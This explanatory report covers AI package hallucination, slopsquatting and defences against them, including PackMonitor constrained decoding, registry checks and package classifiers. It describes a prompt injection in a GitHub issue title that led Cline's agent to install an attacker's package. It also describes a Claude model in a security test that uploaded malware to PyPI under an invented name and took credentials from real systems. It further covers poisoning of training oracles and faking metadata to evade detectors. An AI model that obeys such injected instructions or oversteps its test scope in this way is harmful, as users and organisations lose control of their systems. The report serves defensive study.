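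Durnas's article nevertheless carries the subtitle "The AI Package Hallucination Attack Already Happening", and Aikido makes a tool that blocks malicious packages. Churilov also writes that a popular invented name would bring an attacker a steady stream of installation attempts. The `huggingface-cli` test supports that for one unusually popular name, but `react-codeshift` drew few attempts. Both packages were empty and harmed nobody. Attackers can easily exploit invented names, but the documented harm so far is small. It could grow quickly, since an attacker needs only one name as popular as `huggingface-cli`.

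### Unregistered names in companies' own documentation

A name can also be missing from the registry because somebody's documentation is wrong. In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup that had not yet publicly launched reported on `llms.txt`, a file that a website can use to describe itself to language models and list its most useful pages. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Many sites also publish a longer version called `llms-full.txt`.

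The startup's researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that 120 of the files pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain name. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so the problem affected about one domain in 50.

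Models may have invented some of those names, but TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* mentions other explanations: human error, copying mistakes, and packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned. The researchers single out Clerk, a company that makes login software, in a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's post. Clerk's own instruction file contained a normal-looking install command for a package that was not in the registry.

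The researchers registered a handful of the missing names and published packages under them that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The packages also sent back the names of the programs that had started each installation, which included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

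This is stronger evidence about agents than the download count for `react-codeshift`, because it connects installations to particular programs inside companies. It does not prove that the agents got the names from `llms.txt`, since the same wrong command may have appeared elsewhere in a company's documentation. A few dozen contacts from an unstated number of computers also don't give a rate that applies to other packages. The researchers' write-up, which the podcast AI Security Ops links under the title *Data Became Code*, describes code that only reported back.

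Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told an interviewer that agents treat vendors' documentation as ground truth, and so do the people supervising them. Hertz distinguishes the problem from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to make a model follow hostile instructions. Here, a company can write its instructions in good faith, and the danger begins when a stranger registers a package or domain mentioned in them. A filter that looks for hostile text would find nothing in those instructions.

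Schneier predicts that attackers will exploit this and compares the potential damage to SolarWinds, the 2020 attack in which intruders reached thousands of organisations through an update to widely used network software. The attacks would spread in a similar way, since one wrong line in a vendor's documentation can reach all of its customers, but their scale is much less certain. *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)*, a study by the web analytics vendor Ahrefs, found that hardly any of these files are read. However, that average covers every sort of website, so it is weak evidence about software documentation, which coding agents have good reason to open.

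An unregistered package name in a document has already led to real harm, although the attacker was an AI model in a cybersecurity test. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026) describes how a Claude model found instructions to install a Python package that did not exist, then uploaded malware to PyPI under that name. The package was available for about an hour and reached 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, from which the malware took credentials that gave the model access to more of the company's network. According to an article quoted in the AI Incident Database, PyPI's automated defences removed the package.

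### Text that steers agents towards a chosen package

An attacker who can get text in front of an agent can name the package in that text instead of waiting for the agent to make a mistake. In January 2026, attackers used this method against Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its developers had set up a Claude session to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could start a session by filing a report, and the system did not properly check report titles for hostile instructions.

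On 28 January, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a performance complaint but told an AI agent to install a package from a particular GitHub repository. According to Krebs on Security (2026), which draws on an analysis by the security firm Grith, the attack that began with this report ended with thousands of systems receiving an unwanted copy of OpenClaw, an agent program, with full access to the machine. The attacker supplied both the package's name and its code, so checking that the package existed would not have stopped the installation.

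The rewritten skills that Hsu and colleagues tested work less directly, by making a model invent more names and repeat them more often. An attacker could publish such a skill, see which names it produced, and register the most common ones. The attacker would still have to persuade people to install the skill. Hsu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in experiments rather than finding it in use.

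Honest developers also write for models to get their software recommended. In the conference talk *How We Got LLMs to Recommend Our Open Source Library*, Christopher Burns (2026) describes how the makers of c15t, an open-source library, tried to get models to suggest it. They used short indexes that help agents find the documentation, plain-format pages that take fewer tokens to read, and guidance for coding agents in the package itself. According to the talk's published summary, some of the evidence for these methods is still provisional. The methods aren't deceptive and may help agents use the library correctly, but an attacker can use all of them to promote a malicious package.

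Some website owners are already trying cruder versions. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found that 2.54 per cent of 584,107 `llms.txt` files collected in July 2026, or nearly 15,000, advertised parked domains to agents. A parked domain is a web address that somebody owns but has not built a real site on. Another 1.2 per cent of files contained vocabulary typical of spam, and a small number gave instructions to the model reading them. These counts measure attempts to influence agents, and most of the files are probably never read. An agent that opens one has no simple way to tell a genuine recommendation from an advertisement.

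## Steering the model towards real package names

Developers can reduce the number of invented names before any reach a package manager. They can put real names in the prompt, ask the model to check its own answer, retrain the model, or block non-existent names while it writes. In published tests, only blocking has brought the rate of invented names to zero while the model kept naming packages, but it guarantees only that each name is on a list. The rates below are mention-level, meaning the share of all package references that are invented.

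### Putting real names in the prompt

In retrieval grounding, a program searches a collection of real packages for ones that suit the request and adds them to the prompt. In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had a language model write questions that each package could help answer. This produced 65,000 short statements, each linking a package to a topic. For each prompt, their program found the five statements closest in meaning and added them to it.

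CodeLlama 7B's rate fell by about half, from 26.28 to 13.40 per cent. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's fell less, from 16.14 to 12.24 per cent. The model does not have to use the suggested names, and the five suggestions may not include a suitable package.

Retrieval can also raise the rate. Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small open models in four languages, and the average rate fell from 29.7 to 18.1 per cent, the largest improvement of any method they tested. But on JavaScript the rate rose for seven of the eight models, and the eight-model average rose by 12.7 points. They suspect the npm index or the search settings caused the increase. Because results vary by language, a team should measure the effect in its own language before relying on retrieval.

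The choice of collection also affects security. A newly squatted package is unlikely to be among the 20,000 most popular, but Djire and colleagues searched each language's whole registry, where an attacker could write a package description that matches common requests.

### Asking the model to check its answer

A method that needs fewer resources is to ask the model whether each package it names is real. If the answer is no, the model writes a new response without that name, and the process repeats up to five times. Spracklen and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, because three of the four models they tested could tell real names from invented ones more than 75 per cent of the time.

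The fourth model, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid, so self-checking only reduced its rate of wrong names from 26.28 to 25.51 per cent. DeepSeek Coder's rate fell from 16.14 to 13.04 per cent. Self-checking draws on the same memory that produced the wrong name, and *Names Can Hurt* points out that using a second model helps less if the two models are similar.

Self-checking is more useful when the request contains a false name. When Djire and colleagues put made-up names in their prompts, either retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate of nonexistent names in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. Self-checking cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate on Python from 71.4 per cent to a still high 32.5 per cent, and retrieval cut Gemma 3 4B's from 77.2 to 11.4 per cent.

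### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Spracklen and colleagues removed the invented names from their models' earlier answers and fine-tuned two models on the 560,000 valid responses that remained. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented names fell to 2.66 per cent and CodeLlama's to 10.27 per cent. Adding retrieval and self-checking lowered the rates only slightly more, to 2.40 and 9.32 per cent.

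The method also made both models worse at coding. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, DeepSeek Coder's score dropped from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent and CodeLlama's from 19.6 to 16.4 per cent.

Later methods try to change less of the model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes BOUND, which finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. It then trains small add-ons for them without changing the original weights. The add-ons take up 731 kilobytes, compared with 14.27 gigabytes for a fully retrained model.

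BOUND tested three open models on prompts chosen because they often led to invented names. On prompts not used in training, the average rate of invented names fell from 44.2 to 15.3 per cent. The training helped less on other tasks. The relative reduction was 34.0 per cent when the models wrote `pip install` commands and only 12.8 per cent when they wrote code, where package names come from import statements.

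The same tests show that a low rate of invented names can mislead without a count of the valid packages that the model still names. After full fine-tuning on 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave no invented names when asked for install commands, but it gave no real ones either.

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing something. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, propose a version called adaptive unlearning, which works in a loop:

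1. The model answers a coding prompt several times, and a program looks up every package it names on PyPI.
2. The program labels each token as part of a real package name, part of an invented one, or neither.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while holding all other tokens close to the model's original behaviour.
4. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop starts again.

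Labelling individual tokens lets the training correct one bad name without penalising the good code around it. An early version left the other tokens out of training, and the model's coding ability collapsed. The rate after training was 10.7 per cent without rewording and 3.9 per cent after six rewordings.

In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 21.23 to 2.56 per cent, and its average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6. A 16-billion-parameter model went from 27.75 to 6.13 per cent, but its coding average fell from 77.4 to 73.2. The training used 20 prompts, and the test used 40 rewordings of them. The improvement therefore holds when the prompts are reworded, but nobody has shown that it extends to new tasks.

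### When training learns a squatted name

Adaptive unlearning needs an oracle, a way to decide which package names are real. Here the oracle is PyPI, and an attacker can change what is on it.

Suppose a model often invents the same name for a PDF library, and an attacker registers that name in March. A training run in April that checks names against the registry would label it as real and make the model more likely to suggest the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. The check would not reveal the mistake, because an attacker's registration looks the same as a genuine one. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness if developers filter the examples against a current registry list.

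Spracklen and colleagues recommend training only on a copy of the registry that someone has audited for such packages. A date rule like BOUND's would also help. BOUND counts a package as valid only if PyPI had a release of it before the model's training data ended. An attacker cannot collect a model's invented names until the model is available, so any package registered in response is too late to count. The rule would still accept a package that an attacker had already registered under a name invented by an older model, which matters because different models often invent the same names. It also rejects every genuine package newer than the training data.

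Oracle poisoning is so far a theoretical attack. Churilov notes that the conditions for it occur but are rare, because outsiders registered only about 1 per cent of invented names within six months. However, training would spread the effect of a single bad registration to everyone who uses the model.

### Choosing tokens differently

Another group of methods changes how software picks each token, without changing the model's weights. At every step, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities and selects a token, a process called decoding. In August 2026, Djire and colleagues compared five ways of guiding this selection against retrieval, self-checking and ordinary random sampling. The averages below cover eight models and four languages.

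| Method | How it works | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Adds real package names to the prompt | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most likely token | 25.6% |
| Self-checking | Asks the model to review its answer | 25.6% |
| Nudging | Takes tokens from a second model when the first is unsure | 26.5% |
| Ordinary sampling | Picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities | 29.7% |
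| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one | 29.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies the DoLa comparison only at uncertain points | 33.8% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that the model's late layers rate higher than its early ones | 38.0% |

Three of the five guided methods did no better on average than ordinary sampling. Results varied widely between models. DoLa did very badly on the two DeepSeek models but reduced the rate of invented names for some others. All five methods rely on the model's own probabilities and don't check names against a list of packages. An invented name is often the most likely one, so even greedy decoding got about a quarter of the names wrong.

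Djire and colleagues' correction for standard-library modules can change which method looks better. On Python, without the correction, greedy decoding appears to beat self-checking, at 27.4 against 28.4 per cent (lower is better). With it, self-checking is slightly ahead, at 19.0 against 19.3 per cent.

They also measured whether the recommended packages were any use. Each prompt came from the description of a real package, so they built a reference set from that package and the packages with the most similar descriptions. If $G$ is the set of packages the model names and $R$ is the reference set, then:

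$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{usefulness} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference set has five packages and the model names four, two of which are in the set. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/5 and usefulness is 0.44. An empty answer scores zero, so a method can't do well by making the model name no packages.

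Greedy decoding had the highest usefulness of the methods they scored this way. But all the scores were low, averaging 15.5 out of 100 when the reference set held one package and 4.3 when it held ten. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because a model that names three packages can find at most three of the ten. The measure also counts a suitable package as useless if its description is unusual. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how good the recommendations are.

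### PackMonitor: blocking names that are not on a list

A registry contains a finite number of names, so software can always determine whether a name is in it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prevent a model from completing any package name that is not on a given list. The method requires no retraining and is a form of constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would lead outside a permitted set of strings.

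PackMonitor first has to detect when the model is naming a package. A parser reads the output as the model writes it, separating code blocks from ordinary text and, within code blocks, install commands from other lines. PackMonitor acts only when a line in a code block starts with `pip install`, and then checks every package name until the line ends.

PackMonitor checks each name with a finite automaton built from the list, which is a network of states connected by single characters. Each state represents the part of the name written so far, and a character leads to another state only if it continues at least one permitted name. A state is "accepting" if the text so far is a complete permitted name.

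Models write in tokens, which usually contain several characters, so PackMonitor must also match tokens to the automaton. It stores the model's vocabulary in a token trie, a tree in which tokens that start with the same characters share a branch. It follows the trie and the automaton together to find all the tokens whose characters stay on a permitted path.

It then changes the logits. Let $\ell_t[v]$ be the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, let $s_t$ be the automaton's current state, and let $A(s_t)$ be the set of tokens permitted from that state. The new logit is:

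$$\ell'_t[v] = \begin{cases} \ell_t[v] & \text{if } v \in A(s_t) \\ -\infty & \text{if } v \notin A(s_t) \end{cases}$$

The usual formula, called softmax, converts the new logits into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell'_t[v]}}{\sum_u e^{\ell'_t[u]}}$$

Because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the software can never select a blocked token. PackMonitor lets a space or line break end the name only from an accepting state.

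### An example with five names

Suppose the list contains `google-auth`, `google-cloud-storage`, `googlemaps`, `protobuf` and `requests`, and a user asks for code that reads Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google. The right package is `protobuf`, but Python programs import it as `google.protobuf`. A model may therefore write `pip install google-protobuf`, which Liu and colleagues give as an example of a name missing from their list.

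| Name so far | Characters that can follow | Some permitted tokens | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `g`, `p`, `r` | `google`, `proto`, `requests` | `tensor` |
| `google` | `-`, `m` | `-`, `-cloud`, `maps` | `-proto`, a space |
| `google-` | `a`, `c` | `auth`, `cloud` | `proto` |
| `google-auth` | none, because the name is complete | a space, a line break | `-proto` |

Suppose the model has written `google-` and gives `proto` a logit of 6, `cloud` a logit of 3 and `auth` a logit of 2, with all other tokens negligible. Without PackMonitor, it would write `proto` next about 94 per cent of the time. PackMonitor changes the logit for `proto` to minus infinity, so the model can no longer write `google-protobuf` and instead writes `cloud` 73 per cent of the time and `auth` 27 per cent.

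The model can no longer write `protobuf` either. That name was available at the first token, but the model generated `google` instead, and PackMonitor does not go back to try another start. The user gets `google-cloud-storage` or `google-auth`, which are real packages but not the one they needed. A list of all PyPI names would allow many more ways to continue after `google-`, including obscure packages that the user has even less reason to want.

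### Results

Liu and colleagues built their automaton from all 706,618 names on PyPI at the time. They tested five open models released between August 2023 and September 2024, using tasks that another model had written to provoke invented names. The last column shows PackMonitor's response generation time as a multiple of the original model's.

| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Self-checking | Both | PackMonitor | PackMonitor time |
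|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% | 0% | 1.13 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% | 0% | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% | 0% | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% | 0% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% | 0% | 1.08 |

CodeLlama's 1.30 per cent with retrieval and self-checking combined came largely from naming fewer packages, 231 instead of 1,004. PackMonitor did not cause such a large drop. With it, four of the models named 2 to 11 per cent fewer packages, and CodeLlama named about 50 per cent more, for reasons the study does not explain.

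PackMonitor added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to each response. Building the automaton takes 4.4 seconds for about 700,000 names, so PackMonitor builds it once and saves a copy, which loads in under a tenth of a second. For three million names, which is closer to the size of npm, building takes 21 seconds and loading takes a quarter of a second. Without the saved copy, responses took about three to six times as long as the original model's.

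PackMonitor left all five models' HumanEval scores unchanged, as one would expect, because it acts only on install commands and HumanEval problems do not call for them. This result shows that the parser does not interfere with ordinary code, but it does not show that the packages PackMonitor steers the model towards will work. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning cut CodeLlama's HumanEval score from 18.3 to 4.3 per cent, a much larger loss than Spracklen and colleagues measured.

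### What a rate of zero guarantees

A zero rate means that, in the install commands PackMonitor recognises, every package name is on its list. PackMonitor permits only names from PyPI, and the test counts a name as invented only if it is not on PyPI, so any working version would score zero. The study did not measure how often the model named a real package that was the wrong one, as in the `google-auth` example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid package may still be incompatible with the code.

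The guarantee doesn't cover safety either. If an attacker had registered `google-protobuf` before the researchers copied PyPI's list, PackMonitor would have let the model write it.

The list in the study already lacks around 150,000 of the names now on PyPI, and PackMonitor would block every genuine package among them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend regular updates. But each update also adds any names that attackers have registered since the last one, so a slightly old list gives some protection against newly squatted names.

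PackMonitor also accepts a custom list, such as one that an organisation has reviewed package by package. A squatted name would get onto that list only if a reviewer approved it by mistake. But a short list makes forced substitutions more likely. Once the model has started an install command, the published grammar requires at least one name from the list, so the model cannot stop there and report that nothing suitable is available. An organisation that wants to review requests for new packages may do better to let the model write any name and block the installation afterwards, which leaves a record of what the agent tried to install.

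### Where PackMonitor can be used

PackMonitor changes the logits at every step, so using it requires control of the software that runs the model. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers has that control. Customers of a hosted model usually don't, and would depend on the provider to add PackMonitor. Most of the evidence on recent commercial models therefore concerns systems on which outside users could not install it.

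The parser also covers only some of the ways agents specify packages. Liu and colleagues built and tested it for `pip install` commands in chat responses. They say it could support npm and other package managers, but they did not test this. Their grammar does not include version numbers or options, such as `requests==2.10` or `-r requirements.txt`, and they did not test complete coding-agent workflows.

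Agents often add packages by editing a file instead of writing an install command in a chat. PackMonitor's parser does not monitor `requirements.txt`, Dockerfiles (instructions for building a software environment) or the configuration of automated builds, so an invented name in one of them would reach the package manager unchecked.

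## Looking a name up in the registry before installing

A check that runs after the model has written a name works with any model, including hosted ones. The simplest is an existence check, which looks the name up in the registry before each install and refuses the install if there is no such package. It still lets through squatted names and real packages that the user did not want. Checks on a package's age, maintainers or source code can catch some of those, but attackers can fake much of this information, and legitimate new packages often look just as suspicious.

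### What the check catches

PyPI returns status code 200 if a project exists and 404 if it does not. Any other result, such as a timeout, does not show whether the project exists, so a cautious program should refuse the install and retry the lookup. This should rarely cause delays. Churilov sent 14,821 lookups for PyPI and npm names in November 2026, at no more than one per second to each server, and got no rate-limit or server errors.

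The lookup must query the registry that the package manager will install from. If a company installs from a private registry but the lookup queries PyPI, the company's internal packages will fail the check, or pass because a stranger has published a package under the same name.

| What the name is | Example | Lookup result | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and intended | `tabula-py`, to extract tables from PDFs | Found | The right package installs |
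| Real but unintended | `tabula`, for the same task | Found | The wrong package installs |
| Invented and free | `starlette-reverse-proxy` in 2025 | Not found | The install stops |
| Invented and squatted | The same name after an attacker registers it | Found | The attacker's package installs |

The invented name in the table comes from a real session that Park describes in *Slopsquatting* (2025), a report by the security company Trend Micro. Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool for a small web application. The code crashed, and the tool recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy` to fix it, but PyPI had no package by that name.

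The `tabula` mistake is easy to make because programs load `tabula-py` with the line `import tabula`. In the blog post *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up `tabula` on PyPI in September 2026 and found a tool for formatting plain-text tables, which has nothing to do with PDFs and was last updated in November 2012. The `haystack` package on PyPI searches for data structures in a program's memory, but a developer building a language-model application probably wants `haystack-ai`. Checking only that a name exists on PyPI would not catch either mistake, because both wrong names are real packages.

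The check also raises false alarms, especially when a program applies it to import statements. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, six models each answered 189 realistic Python requests. The only imports that failed the lookup were `dateutil` and `cv2`, both correct module names from real packages. After the researchers added a table of 15 modules whose names differ from their package names, every import passed.

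Schipper looked up all 34 package names that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. The only one not registered was Schipper's own unpublished program, which was installed from the local disk. An early version of Schipper's script had also mistaken the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and all three were registered. One developer's records are too few to give a rate, but they show that finding a name in the registry can mean little.

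### Why the result goes stale

An existence check stops blocking an invented name as soon as somebody registers it, which is when installing it becomes dangerous. The command `npx react-codeshift` would have failed the check until Eriksen registered the name. After that it would have passed, although nobody had changed the skills that contained the command.

Suppose an agent adds an invented name to a project's `requirements.txt` on Monday. A scan finds that the package does not exist, and the team leaves the line in place because there is nothing to install. An attacker registers the name on Wednesday. On Thursday, an automated build looks the name up again. The name now exists, so the check passes and the build installs the attacker's package.

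The team should have removed the name on Monday. Its software could also keep a permanent record of names that fail the check and send any that later appear in the registry to a person for review. A "found" result can become outdated too, because PyPI lets another user register the name of a deleted project.

### How many squatted names get through

Suppose agents name packages 10,000 times and 400 of those references are invented, a rate of 4 per cent, which is close to the rates Churilov measured. If nobody has registered any of the invented names, all 400 references fail the check, but pip would have failed to install them anyway because the packages do not exist.

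Now suppose outsiders have registered 1 per cent of the names, roughly the share in Churilov's data after six months. The existence check rejects about 396 references and passes four, which are the only ones that could run an attacker's code. The check's main benefit is that the agent can correct the other 396 before they end up in files, where they could become dangerous if an attacker later registered the names.

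The figure of four assumes that registered names come up as often as other invented names. But the 1 per cent is a share of distinct names, and some names come up far more often than others. The general formula is:

$$\text{references that pass} = N \times h \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of package references, $h$ is the share of them that are invented, and $r$ is the share of invented references whose names somebody has registered.

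Churilov's data give a rough idea of how much $r$ can vary. All five models invented the same 104 names, which come up far more often than the other invented names. Only one of the 25 names that outsiders registered was among those 104. If each name appeared at the average frequency for its group, the 25 would account for about 66 of 6,363 invented references, which is still 1 per cent. If attackers had instead registered 25 of the 104 shared names, they would have covered about 10 per cent of invented references, and about 41 of the 400 would pass.

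The number also depends on the task. The six models that answered realistic Python requests invented no packages, probably because those requests called for well-known libraries. The other 9,600 references in the example are not all safe, since an unknown number are real packages the user did not want, like `tabula`.

### Leaving the lookup to the agent

Many coding agents can search the web or query a registry themselves. Park compared three of them with models that answered from memory. A model wrote 100 web-development tasks that called for several of the latest Python libraries, and 11 models attempted them. Park then took the ten tasks that produced the most invented names and ran them by hand on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code could search the web, and Cursor had three extra tools for looking up documentation, searching the web and breaking problems into steps.

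According to Park, the agents roughly halved the number of invented names on the hardest tasks, from between two and four to one or two, and Cursor did best. This is weak evidence that live lookup caused the improvement, because Park did not run the same agent with and without its lookup tools, and Cursor chose its own model for each request. Picking the ten worst tasks also favours the agents, because the original models would probably have done better on a second attempt too. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products. The study dates from 2025, so it provides little evidence about current agents.

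Many of the false names also came from the tasks. Park prints five examples in which agents named 11 packages that were not on PyPI. Eight came from the task, which called for libraries such as "GraphitORM" and "VulcanMind". The results therefore partly measure whether an agent accepts a false name from its user. In another example, Park counted `opentelemetry` as invented, although it is a correct import name.

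Having search tools does not guarantee that an agent will check a name. Cursor listed `graphitorm` and `morpher` as requirements in one task and `serverless-python-requirements`, which is an npm plugin, in another. One PyPI query for each name would have caught all three. An organisation that wants every name looked up needs software that runs a lookup before every install, whether or not the model runs one itself. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a shorter web version of the study, suggests putting lookups in the agent's prompt, but warns that they give a false sense of security.

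### Checking more than existence

Registries also publish information about each package, such as when it first appeared, who maintains it and where its source code is. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that malicious packages tend to have missing links, shorter descriptions, and fewer authors and dependencies. It advised against relying heavily on these signs, because attackers can easily change them once they know detectors use them.

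*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection* adds three such rules to an existence check, all limited to packages registered within the past 180 days. A package scores 0.40 if it has a single release, 0.30 if it has no named author and 0.25 if its description is at most one word long. If several rules apply, the highest score counts. The scores are meant as probabilities that a name is invented or squatted, but the researchers chose them by judgement.

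They tested the rules on 1,734 answers, 600 of them to requests that named obscure or made-up libraries. The rules added ten warnings, all about two young packages with no named author, `pyzenith` and `chartcraft`. The researchers do not suggest that either is malicious, and they counted all ten warnings as false alarms. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, fell from 95.6 to 91.5 per cent. The extra rules caught no confirmed squat, so the test does not show how well they would detect one. The author rule is also likely to flag many legitimate packages, since Python's packaging standard leaves the author field empty when a publisher supplies a name and email address together.

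Name similarity alone causes even more false alarms. In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged for confusing names but malware analysis had not. They judged 464 harmless and suspected the other 137 were attacks that had not yet added malware.

Jiang and colleagues then built a filter that uses other information to clear harmless packages. For example, it favours packages that have more than five versions, or that have a different purpose from the package they resemble or share a maintainer with it. The filter cleared 399 of the 464 harmless packages, but it also cleared 53 of 443 real attacks. When a security company used the system for three months, its analysts confirmed 301 threats and recorded 1,260 false alarms, though some of those were suspicious packages they could not confirm either way.

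These systems look for imitations of popular packages, so they suit typosquatting better than slopsquatting, where many names do not closely resemble a real one.

### A classifier tested with local coding models

*Names Can Hurt*, published in August 2026, studies models small enough for developers to run themselves. Its detector first checks whether a name is on PyPI. If it is, a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, classifies the package as suspicious or not. The trees use ten features. Eight describe the name, including its length, whether it contains words like "pro" or "magic", and how closely it resembles any of 15,000 popular package names. The other two, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, account for 82 per cent of the classifier's signal.

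The researchers trained a separate classifier on the names produced by each of seven models, then tested each classifier on names from all seven. In their first test, many names appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could succeed by remembering them. When they repeated the test with no overlap, F1 scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. F1 is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 when there are none. The classifiers did about as well on other models' names as on names from the model they were trained on, so one classifier may be enough for all seven models.

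However, the test sets were very small, with between two and 12 invented names for each model. For two of the models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 1, so those results are almost uninformative. The random forest also did no better than a one-line rule that flags any package with neither a maintainer nor a GitHub link, averaging 0.98 against the rule's 0.99. A name that is missing from PyPI has neither by definition, so the rule always flags it. If most of the invented names in the data were unregistered, these high scores are weak evidence that the classifier can recognise a squatted package.

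The researchers also built the detector into an agent and gave it 300 requests, of which 105 were designed to provoke invented names. The agent started with Llama 3.1 8B. If the detector flagged a package, the agent retried once, and if the retry was also flagged, it passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. It finished with no flagged packages on 228 requests, or 76 per cent. The smaller model used up its attempts on 73 per cent of the most misleading kind of request and on none of the data-engineering requests.

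Across all these runs, the detector flagged 179 package references. PyPI had no package for 89 of them. The other 90 passed the existence check, but the classifier marked them as suspicious. The researchers describe these 90 as squats or low-quality lookalikes, and Schipper cites them as evidence that an existence check misses half the problem.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Of the 90 flags, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are all correct module names from well-known packages. The detector collects names from import statements as well as install commands, so many of these flags may have been for correct code. It has a table that matches modules to packages, but uses it only when a name is missing from PyPI, so that a package an attacker registers under a module's name can still be flagged. `pil` exists on PyPI, so the detector did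 not use the table for it. The other 36 flags are 20 per cent of the total, and the researchers have not checked all of those packages.

*Names Can Hurt* calls self-checking a baseline but gives no results for it, so it does not show whether the classifier works better than asking the model to review its own answer. The nearest comparison is the switch to the larger Llama model, which produced an answer with no flagged packages in only 14 of 85 cases and often repeated the smaller model's invented names. But the larger model was writing a new answer rather than reviewing an existing one.

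### What attackers can fake

*Names Can Hurt* does not test its classifier against an attacker who fills in convincing details. It also notes that PyPI's public data usually omit maintainers, so in live use the maintainer count is often zero even for real projects. The one-line rule then depends almost entirely on the GitHub link, which an attacker can add in seconds.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, measured how much faked details can matter. They trained classifiers on known attacks and honest packages, then changed all the easily faked information about the attacks to look harmless. In one dataset, a classifier that used only names and easily faked information caught 91 per cent of attacks before the change and 11 per cent after it. A version that used age and release history instead stayed at 90 per cent, but only because the test did not change those features.

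Comparing a package's files and code with those of the package it imitates also helped, but many invented names have no real package to compare with. The full system, which combined all these features, fell only from 92 to 85 per cent on the same dataset. On a harder dataset it fell from 64 to 43 per cent, while a version without the easily faked information stayed at 61 per cent.

| Signal | Possible rule | How an attacker could get past it | Honest packages it would stop |
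|---|---|---|---|
| Age | At least 180 days old | Register early and wait | All new projects, about 135,000 at PyPI's current pace |
| Downloads | At least 5,000 a week | Download the package repeatedly with a script | Nearly all new projects and many specialised ones |
| Maintainers | At least one listed | Fill in a name | Any whose maintainers are missing from the public data |
| Linked source | A link to GitHub | Link to somebody else's repository | Those hosted elsewhere or without a link |
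| Releases | More than one | Publish several versions in a day | New projects with only a first release |
| Name similarity | Not close to a popular name | Choose an invented name that resembles nothing | 464 of the 601 that Jiang and colleagues examined |

A package's age is the hardest of these signals to fake quickly, which is partly why several package managers now offer cooldowns for new releases. But an attacker can wait before adding malware. Jiang and colleagues found that in 32 of 240 malicious npm packages, the malware arrived at least five days after the first release.

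An age rule also blocks many honest packages for every squat. In about the time PyPI takes to gain those 135,000 projects, outsiders registered 22 of the PyPI names in Churilov's data. Even if all 22 were malicious, the rule would apply to more than 6,000 other projects for each one. How much this disrupts agents' work depends on how often they request new packages. An agent working from memory seldom will, because its model was trained before those packages existed, but an agent that searches the web may do so often.

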